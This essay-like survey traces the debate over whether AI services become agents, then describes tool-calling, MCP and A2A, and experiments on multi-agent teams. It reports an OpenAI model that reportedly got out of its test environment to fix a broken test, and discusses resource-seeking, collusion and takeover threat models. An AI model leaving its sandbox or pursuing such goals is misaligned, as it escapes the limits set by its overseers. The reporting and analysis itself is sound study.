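Many AI safety researchers feared that a highly capable AI would try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler's reply draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its goal can be. If so, a highly intelligent system could have the goal of translating a page by noon, and it would gain nothing from acquiring resources it couldn't use before then.

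He also answers an argument from decision theory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns agents whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency. It proves that such an agent acts as if it gave each outcome *o* a numerical utility *u*(*o*) and chose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

Some writers inferred from the theorem that any competent AI would be a single-minded maximiser. Drexler points out that its conditions are easy to satisfy. A program that never acts satisfies them, as does one that gives every outcome the same utility. So does a program that acts only once, since it can't be inconsistent. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an AI will have ambitious goals.

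Shah also argues that strongly optimising a system for a narrow task during training should weed out elaborate long-term scheming, because scheming uses up effort without improving the result. He compares this to engineers optimising a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers.

Ngo replies that developers may not train their systems on narrow tasks. Humans became intelligent by interacting freely with the world, and many researchers expected to create AGI by letting agents learn in simulated worlds. Someone could sell such an agent as a service, but its training would not have given it bounded aims. Drexler accepts that this kind of training carries special risks but argues that human-like skills do not imply human-like goals. Ngo sums up his position as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak services are hard to combine into something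 that can compete with a unified agent.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), holds that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model found a new way to its result when the usual one failed, which is good evidence of agency. The case shows that a limited task does not guarantee limited methods, but the testers had set the model's goal, which was bounded rather than open-ended.

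By 2023 Drexler himself was less reassuring on this point. He wrote that language models can play almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world, and can in effect become that character if someone prompts them to.

### Does the whole need one?

Drexler calls the case that services with modest goals might collectively behave like one ambitious agent "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents can end up with one result when they would all prefer another. For example, suppose three services vote on three plans, ranking them ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no set of utilities can describe the group's preferences.

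He also argues that a client can use the services in a collection separately, for example by asking one for a proposal and a competing one to criticize it. Services that are fixed functions cannot collude, because they cannot negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes. This principle is useful to designers, but it offers less protection once services keep memories or learn from one another.

The argument about utilities proves that a collection of services need not be a maximiser, but a particular collection could still be one. The argument also sets a higher standard for agency than most people use. A company whose directors sometimes vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A will still find a new supplier when the old one goes bankrupt, which is enough to make it an agent in the sense defined in the opening section.

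Writers who took up Drexler's ideas in 2024 divided agency into four parts: goals, an understanding of the situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to act. Different systems can supply each part. In a company, for example, the legal form supplies a goal, the board plans, and the staff gather information and do the work. If that is right, AI services that are not agents individually could together form one. The same writers thought it might be hard in practice to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own.

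Ngo's main objection to this premise is that someone or something has to choose which services to combine on a new task. He thinks an overseer that does this well will need a broad understanding of the world and very long training episodes. If it developed goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would still disagree about how well tasks can be divided. The builders of blackboard systems had similarly concluded that deciding what to do next requires its own knowledge.

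Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems might then merge into one, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

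Drexler's report is more hopeful about the role of people at the top. It argues that speed matters in tactics but the quality of the decision matters more in strategy, and that an AI that could make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. Amdahl's law supports him on speed. If a strategy takes six months to carry out and the executive spends a day choosing it, removing the executive saves less than 1 percent of the time. But this doesn't answer Ngo's point about quality, and advanced chess suggests that human choices can eventually make the result worse. Unlike chess players, though, the people running a company also have to decide what counts as winning, and better advice doesn't settle that.

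### Four routes to agency

People in this debate described at least three different processes by which tools become agents, though they often wrote as if they were making a single prediction. The hypothesis that connecting tools produces agency would require a fourth process.

| Route | How it works | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Someone deliberately builds an agent, perhaps from existing services | Armstrong, Drexler, Ngo |
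| Competition | Users of agents outperform users of tools, so agents spread | Gwern, Ngo |
| Training | A component that learns to plan acquires goals | Yudkowsky, Gwern, Ngo |
| Connection | Components without open-ended goals form an agent once they interact | Nobody as a main claim, though Drexler allows for it |

The least speculative possibility is that people will build general agents. Drexler expected advanced services to make agents easier to build, and said in 2023 that language models had brought general agents closer than he had thought. He still saw no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than services, but thought they would likely be developed. According to the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want it.

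Competition usually leads a firm to build its own agent after it loses business to a rival's. Gwern's example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learns from the results of its recommendations.

In the training route, the agent develops inside one component. Gwern suggests that a powerful tool's internal planner might come upon dangerous intermediate goals while working out how to plan. The essay says this worry was "mostly theoretical" until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned to imitate agents just by predicting text. Imitating an agent in a story is weaker evidence of agency than keeping to a goal when circumstances change, but a model that can imitate an agent may need only a prompt and some tools to attempt to keep to a goal.

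The idea that agency could emerge from connecting tools has the fewest defenders. Drexler accepts that the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern", but he attributes it to evolutionary pressure, which falls under competition. He expects bad interactions between services to be routine and thinks researchers will learn from experience how to handle them.

Gwern's account of Google Maps comes closest to a real case. Each driver asks for the fastest route, but so many follow the directions that they change the traffic and can slow everybody down. This slowdown is not a goal of the program or of any driver, so it is an effect of their interaction. But if the city opened a new road and the jam cleared, nothing in the network would act to restore it.

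## Language models that call tools and the protocols that connect them, 2022–2026

The debate about tools and services was mostly about systems that nobody had built yet. From 2022, developers connected language models to ordinary programs such as calculators, search engines and databases, and by 2026 many of them used shared standards to do it. Unlike blackboard systems and shared knowledge bases, these combinations can handle many tasks their builders never prepared for. It is less clear whether this ability comes from the connections or from the language model.

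### The tool-calling loop

The first systems were fairly simple. In May 2022, AI21 Labs described MRKL, a system in which a router sent each question to a suitable module, such as a language model, a calculator or a currency converter. Meta's Toolformer (February 2023) learned to insert calls to a few outside programs into its own text. It had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), but because it could use a calculator, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several sets of arithmetic problems. A month later, researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft published HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT split a request into tasks and used descriptions of other AI models to choose one for each task. OpenAI added tool calling to its programming interface in June 2023, and its competitors followed.

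A language model only produces text, so it can't run a program by itself. Ordinary software around it, called the host, does everything else. The host sends the model the user's request, a description of each available tool and the history of the task so far. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and inputs. If the model writes a call, the host passes it to the tool, adds the call and its result to the history, and sends the updated history back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without a call or the host reaches a step limit.

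In symbols, let *q* be the request, *D* the tool descriptions and *H*ₜ₋₁ the history before step *t*. The model *M* chooses an action, the host obtains the result *o*ₜ, and the history grows by both:

*a*ₜ = *M*(*q*, *D*, *H*ₜ₋₁)

*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ + (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Suppose someone is leaving for a meeting and asks whether to take a coat. The host offers a calendar tool, `find_event`, and a weather tool, `get_weather`. Its first message to the model contains the question and descriptions of both tools. To find the meeting's location, the model writes a call to `find_event` with the date "today". The calendar program accepts only numerical dates, so it returns an error that gives the required format and the current date.

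The host adds the error to the history and runs the model again. This time the model writes `{"name": "find_event", "arguments": {"date": "2026-09-14"}}`, and the calendar returns "Budget review, 3 pm, 11 Wall Street".

On its third run, the model receives everything so far. The calendar entry doesn't name a city, but the model's training text included a great deal about Wall Street, so the model calls `get_weather` with the location "New York". The result is a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. On its fourth run, the model writes that a coat isn't necessary. This output contains no call, so the host shows it to the user and stops.

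Nobody had written a rule about coats or a link from the calendar to the weather service. The language model determined that one tool's output should go to another and put that output into a usable form. Nothing in the opening section's box of separate programs could do either job. People wrote the host's loop, but the same loop would work for a question about tax.

### The Model Context Protocol

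At first, developers had to write a separate connector for each combination of host and tool. With a common standard, each host and each tool needs only one connector, a reduction like the one KIF offered for translation. According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), two engineers at the AI company Anthropic began work on such a standard in the summer of 2024. Anthropic released it that November as the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

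MCP has three kinds of participant. The host is the application the person uses, and it runs the loop described above. A server is a program that offers tools, such as access to a database or to the 3D-modelling program Blender. For each server, the host creates a client that communicates only with that server.

A client can list a server's tools by sending the request `tools/list`. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, a weather tool has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a schema that requires one piece of text, a city name or zip code. When the model chooses the tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns the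 result. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", but recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

The specification also separates two kinds of failure. A malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model is less likely to fix. A date in the wrong format produces an ordinary result marked as an error, which hosts should pass to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. Hearsay-II could also recover when its search stalled, but only because a programmer had written a knowledge source for that situation.

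Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers don't share a store. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host keeps the full history. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has also had no sessions, so a server can't rely on the connection to link one request to the next. Removing sessions makes it easier to spread heavy traffic over many machines.

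It also gives the model more to keep track of. If a shop's server creates a basket, for example, it returns a label such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model has to include that label each time it adds an item. Without the label, the server cannot identify the basket.

### Agent2Agent

MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, how it hands work to another agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol assumes the other agent is opaque, meaning that the delegating agent has no access to the other's tools, memory, model or plan.

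A2A defines four objects. An agent card is a public file that lists an agent's skills, its address and how to log in. A message carries text, data or files between agents. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and state, and an artifact is what the task produces.

In Ghumare's example, a planning agent needs a driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls, and another company's agent plans routes. The planning agent fetches the route agent's card from a fixed address on that company's website and sends it the request in ordinary English. The route agent may answer at once, or it may open a task.

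A new task starts as "submitted" and becomes "working". If the route agent lacks the passenger's choice of terminal, it can change the state to "input required" and wait. A similar state covers missing authorisation. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the planner can't reopen it. Version 1.0 also has a ninth state, a placeholder for "unspecified". If the task succeeds, the planner receives the route as an artifact but gets no information about how the route agent found it, which may well have involved calling several MCP servers.

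The "rejected" state lets an A2A agent turn down work, which a tool in the strict sense never does. But a very simple program could also reject requests, for example every one that mentions a foreign city. The protocol standardises the messages but does not specify whether an agent card represents an agent, a tool or a person.

Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes several uses outside the laboratory. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands long-running jobs to agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to such assistants so that users can ask them to start a video call. These uses are closer to the agents in Berners-Lee's 2001 article than anything the Semantic Web had produced by 2007, although starting a video call is much simpler than the article's example of finding a physical therapist for a character's mother.

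### Finding tools and agents

In both protocols, somebody usually has to decide in advance which servers or agents to connect. In *ARD Specification*, Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) propose a standard called Agentic Resource Discovery to change this. They point out that most language models choose tools by reading every description, which becomes impractical when there are thousands. If each description took 100 words, a model with 10,000 tools would have to read a million words before it started work.

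The introduction to the *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* argues that finding tools and agents, rather than calling them, is now the bottleneck. Under the specification, a publisher describes a tool or agent once, on its own website. Search services index these descriptions, and a host asks one of the services what could help with a task. The model then sees a short list of results. Microsoft, which is developing the standard with Google, Nvidia and others, announced it alongside a GitHub feature that finds and calls suitable tools while a programming assistant is working.

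This takes part of the controller's job away from the language model. If a search service leaves the best tool off its list, the model can't choose it. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, notes that control over how people find services also affects which services they can find. That may be one reason so many companies want their own standard. Her list of alternatives includes the Agent Network Protocol, a Cisco-led project called AGNTCY and three different protocols abbreviated as ACP.

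R. V. Guha, who co-wrote the proposal, worked on Cyc in its early years and later helped design RDF, the Semantic Web's data format. The August 2026 version of his new standard uses JSON-LD, a related format in which each term belongs to a named vocabulary. Publishers can add their own vocabularies, and a search service indexes the terms it recognises and keeps the rest. Formal vocabularies are therefore in use again, this time for finding tools, but they require less agreement than the ontologies of the 1990s did. A model can use tools from two publishers who haven't agreed on their terms.

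### Governance and adoption

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now governs both MCP and A2A. Anthropic's MCP moved there in December 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes this as a move out of the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio, which explains why accounts from July and September 2026 name different owners. By October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations. Its August list of projects did not include Agentic Resource Discovery, which was still a proposal.

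MCP has grown quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 90 million downloads of its main software kits in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) measures use more directly, reporting that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, though the foundation doesn't give the number of calls. The foundation also reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, which shows interest but not how much work agents hand to one another.

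Most of the available tools probably get little use. AgentMarketIndex, a small tracking site, listed 78,140 servers in *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* on 5 December 2026. It could measure installs for about a third of them, and ten servers accounted for 65 percent of those installs. If connecting more components made these systems general, most of the listed servers would contribute very little.

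### What replaced the ontology and the scheduler

The new protocols do many of the same jobs as the older systems.

| | Blackboard systems | KQML | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where partial results are | A store that all knowledge sources share | Each program's own store | The host's history, plus whatever each server or agent keeps |
| What selects the next component | A scheduler with hand-written criteria | The sending program, or a facilitator that routes messages | Usually a language model |
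| How a component shows what it can do | A formal condition for acting | Registration with a facilitator | A description in ordinary language, with a schema for a tool's inputs |
| What fixes the meaning of terms | Levels and labels chosen by the programmers | An ontology named in the message | The schema for the form of the data, the model's reading for the rest |

KQML is a closer ancestor of these protocols than the blackboard is. Its facilitators did roughly what the new search services do, and its `monitor` message resembles the notifications that an A2A agent sends when a task changes state. MCP is less like a blackboard than it may appear, because its servers don't have access to one another's results. A server can use another's results only if the model copies the relevant part into a new call.

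The largest difference is in how the parts interpret each other's messages. Programs that used KQML needed a shared ontology to avoid mistakes such as the misplaced airport. An example in the MCP specification could cause a similar mistake. One version of its weather tool returns "72°F", and another returns the number 22.5, with "Temperature in celsius" in the schema. A conventional program written for the first version would fail with the second, or misread 22.5 as Fahrenheit. A language model can read the schema and convert the number.

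The model still needs text that explains what the data means. If a server returned 22.5 with no unit, the model would have to infer the unit from the season and the place, and it might be wrong. Descriptions can also mislead. Ghumare says the example requests on an agent card are closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. Agreeing on an ontology took a lot of work, but promotional wording could not cause a program that followed it to misread a term.

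Some developers of language-model systems have gone back to strict formats for this reason. *Towards Faithful Sentimental Image Captioning via Evidence-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes several agents that use a shared blackboard to write emotionally coloured captions for pictures. Each agent reads only the fields it needs and writes back data of a fixed type. The paper argues that free conversation between the agents would let errors spread. Strict formats are sensible for a system with one job, because its designers can list the fields in advance, which would be much harder for a general assistant.

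Tool descriptions that are easy to write also help with the incentive problem that held back the Semantic Web. A company that writes an MCP server today can describe a tool with a few sentences of English and a schema, and millions of people already have a host that can read them.

### A blackboard of language models

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) revives the blackboard to solve a problem with central control. The task was to answer questions from a large collection of data files without being told which files were relevant. A single model can't fit all the files into its input. A controller that assigns the work needs accurate information about what each helper can do, which it often lacks.

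The system first used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to group the files by name. For example, it put the files from the US National Interagency Fire Center under the heading "NIFC Wildfire Statistics". A separate file agent then examined each group and worked out how to load and process the data. Another agent could search the web.

A main agent could take at most ten actions to answer each question. It could plan, reason about what it had found, run code, ask for help or give its answer as a program. To ask for help, it posted a request on the blackboard without naming a recipient. Each helper read the request and decided whether it could help. A file agent that volunteered would explain which files were relevant and how to load them, and the main agent could use the advice or ignore it.

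Salemi and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions. One, KramaBench, already required systems to find the right files, and they adapted the other two to require this by pooling the files from many questions. They compared the blackboard with a system that retrieved files by search, another whose controller assigned the work, and existing data-science agents. The blackboard's success rate was 13 to 57 percent higher than the best alternative's in relative terms, so if the best alternative had solved 30 questions in 100, the blackboard would have solved between 34 and 47. It also scored up to 9 percent higher, again in relative terms, on a combined measure of how many of the right files it found and how few wrong ones it included.

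The gains are large enough to suggest that how components are connected matters even when they are language models. Hearsay-II's developers had found the same with hand-written components when they removed the scheduler. But the new system resembles the old one less than its name implies. Only the main agent could read the helpers' replies, so the helpers could not influence each other. The main agent also asked all the questions, combined the replies and decided when to stop. In Hearsay-II, one program's guess could trigger another program, and the answer grew out of many such steps.

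The experiment also provides little evidence about whether connecting systems creates general ability, because every agent in it was a language model that could already read a question on an unfamiliar subject and judge whether a file was relevant. The blackboard helped the main agent find information, but that agent could already write a program to use the information.

### Where the general ability is

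Tool-calling systems may have succeeded because connecting enough tools produced the breadth that earlier projects had hoped for, or because a component that was already general made the connections useful. Experiments that change one part of the system and hold the rest fixed can help decide between these explanations.

In one such experiment, *MCP-Universe* (2025), Ziyang Luo and colleagues at Salesforce gave different language models the same tasks and the same eleven MCP servers, for jobs such as planning routes, managing code and analysing finances. GPT-5 completed 43.7 percent of the tasks, Grok 4 completed 33.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 29.4 percent. Newer models have since replaced all three, but these results show how much performance can vary between models with identical tools. GPT-5 completed about 50 percent more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that difference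 may come from practice with tool calls rather than broader ability, since developers train their models on such calls to different degrees.

The opposite experiment keeps the model and removes the tools. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The model got 45.8 percent right when it could search the web and run code, and 37.5 percent, about four-fifths of that score, with no tools. This test favours a model without tools because people wrote the questions for someone sitting an exam. Such a model could not complete a task such as moving a meeting.

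Even without tools, the model can often work out what should happen. In Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026), the developer Rafael Granados describes how a model without tools lists the steps, such as opening the calendar and finding the document, and the user becomes its "hands". He adds that the model has to guess what happened after each step, and that a wrong guess can waste hours. Tools let the model act and give it accurate information about the results, both of which matter a great deal in practice, but they don't seem to be the source of its ability to plan an unfamiliar task.

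A third experiment complicates the idea that the general ability must be in the controller. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Hongjin Su, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia and elsewhere trained a small language model (8 billion parameters) to direct tools that included much larger models. It scored 37.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1 percent for GPT-5, one of the best systems of the time, and was about 2.5 times as efficient. The lead is small, but a weak model had learned to direct stronger ones well enough to match GPT-5.

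The controller in that system needed little knowledge of chemistry or history, because it could send questions to a model that had it. Its skill was in choosing which component to call and judging whether the reply was good enough. This supports the blackboard designers' view that control is itself a kind of knowledge. It gives little support to the first reading, because the tools included some of the most general models available, and even the small controller could interpret almost any request in English, which no blackboard scheduler could do.

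The historical record is the best evidence for the second reading. The projects of the 1990s had message formats, facilitators and shared libraries, but their systems stayed narrow. Today's protocols carry similar messages between similar kinds of program, with a language model at one end, and the same host can control music software, a desk robot or a 1980s Japanese computer. Soria Parra and Delimarsky mention one MCP server that connects agents to industrial robots without changing the robots' code. Other things have changed since the 1990s too, including computer speed and the number of online services. But any of these systems would become narrow if a fixed schedule replaced its language model, whereas swapping the robot for a spreadsheet would leave the system about as general as before.

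Supporters of the first reading can fairly reply that general ability means doing tasks, and that a model which can only describe the steps doesn't have it. On that definition the whole system is more general than the model alone, and it passes the first of the four tests in the opening section. It also passes the second, since nobody prepared it for most of the tasks people give it. The fourth test concerns where the choice of what to do next comes from, and with a single tool-calling model, it usually comes from one component. Minsky warned about this kind of theory, which explains a clever machine by putting something clever inside it.

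A2A spreads the choice over several components, because each agent that accepts a task can plan its own part of it. Even so, the designers of such networks don't expect to build them from narrow parts. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open network with no central controller. A computer in a file-sharing network only has to check whether it holds a particular file, but one in the proposed network might be asked to analyse a dataset, write a report and draw the figures, and would have to judge whether it could help. To make that judgment, every node has a general-purpose agent with a language model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues have simulated parts of this network and built a prototype of its identity checks, but not the whole network.

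## Whether teams of agents can do what no member can

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers networks whose members can be more specialised than those Zhang and colleagues propose. It sets out the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that AGI will first appear in a group of agents rather than in a single one. It cites Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services as a precedent, but is mainly concerned with a patchwork AGI that nobody plans and that people may not notice at first.

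### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason like a PhD student about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers add to this unevenness by giving each agent different tools and often tuning its instructions and control software for one field at the expense of others. If such agents can communicate, each can pass a task to whichever agent does it best, and they can divide up a task that none of them could do alone.

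Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that a group of agents can produce but, they assume, no single member could. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and A writes the summary.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect economics to favour groups of agents. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates a market for specialists. Protocols such as MCP and A2A let agents find and combine these specialists' skills. They think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network of agents will remain sparse if connecting them stays expensive, but it could grow very quickly if the cost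 falls to almost nothing.

General ability might then arrive gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone adds a better orchestrator to a network that already has the skills. The network might also have no orchestrator, since agents could look each other up in directories or buy each other's services. Some members could be human. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives.

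One suggested test for a patchwork AGI is whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough different fields. This combines the first two of the four questions in the opening section, and it requires finding out what the members can do alone. In the financial example, B, C and D differ mainly in their tools. One agent with a search engine, a document parser and a way to run code might be able to write the whole report. If so, the group had access to more tools than each member did, but no new ability.

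Differences in access can still be a good reason to connect agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that local data, tools and permissions limit what any single agent can do, however capable it is. A hospital's agent, for instance, may be able to answer a question about patient records that the hospital could never give to an outside agent.

### How narrow are the members?

Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model had come close to having all the abilities AGI requires. As evidence, they cited a 2025 finding that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that would take a person three hours. Models have improved a great deal since then.

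Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that one model answered two unsolved questions about black holes, produced its own designs for three electronic devices that worked, helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and made substantial progress on robotics tests. Companies choose their best examples for such announcements, so the list is better evidence of breadth than of reliability. It also leaves out most of the physical work that people routinely do. So it may still be true that no single model is an AGI, but it's no longer reasonable to call the best models narrow.

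A team of broad models that covered each other's remaining gaps would satisfy the patchwork hypothesis, which doesn't require the members to be narrow. But such a team, like today's tool-calling systems, would not be evidence for the older idea that connecting narrow parts produces general ability.

If a network of cheap specialists hands unfamiliar tasks to a broad model whenever the specialists fail, its general ability comes largely from that model. The specialists may well still do most of the work and save a lot of money.

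### How a team can look better without emergence

Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem. Ten copies of it try independently, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. The team fails only if all ten copies fail, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The team succeeds 89 percent of the time and each member alone succeeds 20 percent of the time, but the copies never interacted. One agent making ten independent attempts would do exactly as well. The improvement comes from the extra attempts and the checker, so it isn't emergence in the sense used here.

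It also depends heavily on the checker being perfect. If the team had to pick one of its ten answers at random, its success rate would fall back to 20 percent. If the checker accepted every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten, a team that submitted the first accepted answer would succeed about 69 percent of the time.

The attempts must also be independent. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one model and list this as an advantage, since copies should cooperate more easily. But copies also tend to have the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, a model with a 20 percent success rate always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, so ten copies are no better than one.

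Long tasks have the opposite problem. If a job has twenty steps, each step depends on the one before, and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance of completing the job is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This applies to a single agent as much as to a team, but a team may add handovers. If a different agent does each step, and each of the nineteen handovers passes on everything the next agent needs 98 percent of the time, the chance of success drops to about 24 percent. A checker that caught every failed step and allowed one more independent try would raise the original twenty-step job's chance of success to about 95 percent.

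A team can beat a single agent just because it makes more attempts or has a better way to check its answers. A fair test has to give the single agent the same tools and the same amount of computation.

### Single agents and teams with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a large test of this kind, with 260 combinations of model, team design and type of task. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each working alone and in four kinds of team. In the first, members worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the third, members debated as equals. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some discussion between members.

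Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The agents in a team shared that budget.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change, best team design | Relative change, worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
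| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all the tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. That average hides very large differences between tasks.

The financial result is this experiment's best support for the patchwork hypothesis, and the task resembles Tomašev and colleagues' own example. A single agent went through its sources one at a time and didn't cover enough of them. In the orchestrated team, one member took news and regulation, another took company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. Success rose from 34.9 percent with the single agent to 63.1 percent with the team. But the members had the same tools and usually the same underlying model, so the gain must have come mostly from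 dividing the work and very little from complementary skills.

Giving a team a task that doesn't divide can create unnecessary work. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between members used up much of the budget.

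Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 teams that did web research, which comes closer to testing whether different members complement each other. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams in which no agent directed the others scored 2 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member. Because all the models were general-purpose, the experiment is only weak evidence about teams of true specialists.

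The paper's best-known conclusion is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This fits the table fairly well, with office work as a partial exception, but the statistical case is weaker than the paper suggests. Its strictest check supports the unsurprising finding that teams also do better on tasks that are easy for a single agent, but not the separate estimate that extra agents help less on easy tasks, partly because there were only six types of task. The 45 percent threshold is best treated as a rough guide.

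### What goes wrong in teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues had already identified 14 ways that teams of language models fail. Kim and colleagues adopted that paper's three broad categories of failure: badly specified tasks, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking.

Teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment made some errors less often than single agents and others more often. Single agents left out information they had established earlier in 16 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the setting, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8 percent. But teams that combined an orchestrator with discussion made new errors in 12 percent of cases, when members misread messages, took on conflicting jobs or disagreed about the current state of the work.

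Teams whose members worked separately did worst, with an average success rate of 37.0 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for single agents. The ten independent tries in the calculation above had a perfect checker, but these teams had none. Their final step joined the members' answers without comparing them.

Coordination also took time. A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning on average and a team of equals about 26. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* for a team of *n* agents:

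*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

On this curve, doubling a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. If the budget is fixed, each member has less of it left for reasoning as the team grows. But the curve comes from small teams, and a team whose members don't all need to talk to each other might avoid the problem.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion for questions that require linking several facts, answered without outside tools. They compared one agent with five team designs, using four models and budgets from 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, and the best team design, a debate, answered 38.8 percent. At 10,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6 and 42.0 percent. Teams did better only at 100 tokens,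 which was too few for either to reason usefully.

Their explanation uses information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a team's members write from that material. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises, so passing messages can lose information but can't create it.

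The inequality applies to an ideal reader, but real models lose track of long or confusing material. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text with random words. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens, but a team working in sequence was clearly ahead at 70 percent.

The inequality also assumes that everything in the messages comes from material the single agent already has, so it doesn't apply when a helper can open a database that the single agent can't. Differences in access are therefore a better basis for the patchwork hypothesis than adding members who all reason about the same text.

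Tran and Kiela's error counts show how much a good checker could add. On 1,175 questions, one of Google's models answered 389 correctly when it worked alone and 337 as a sequential team. But the team got 72 right that the single agent missed. A checker that could always pick the correct answer from the two would have scored 461, or 39 percent instead of 33. This would have used twice the budget, and two attempts by the single agent might have done as well.

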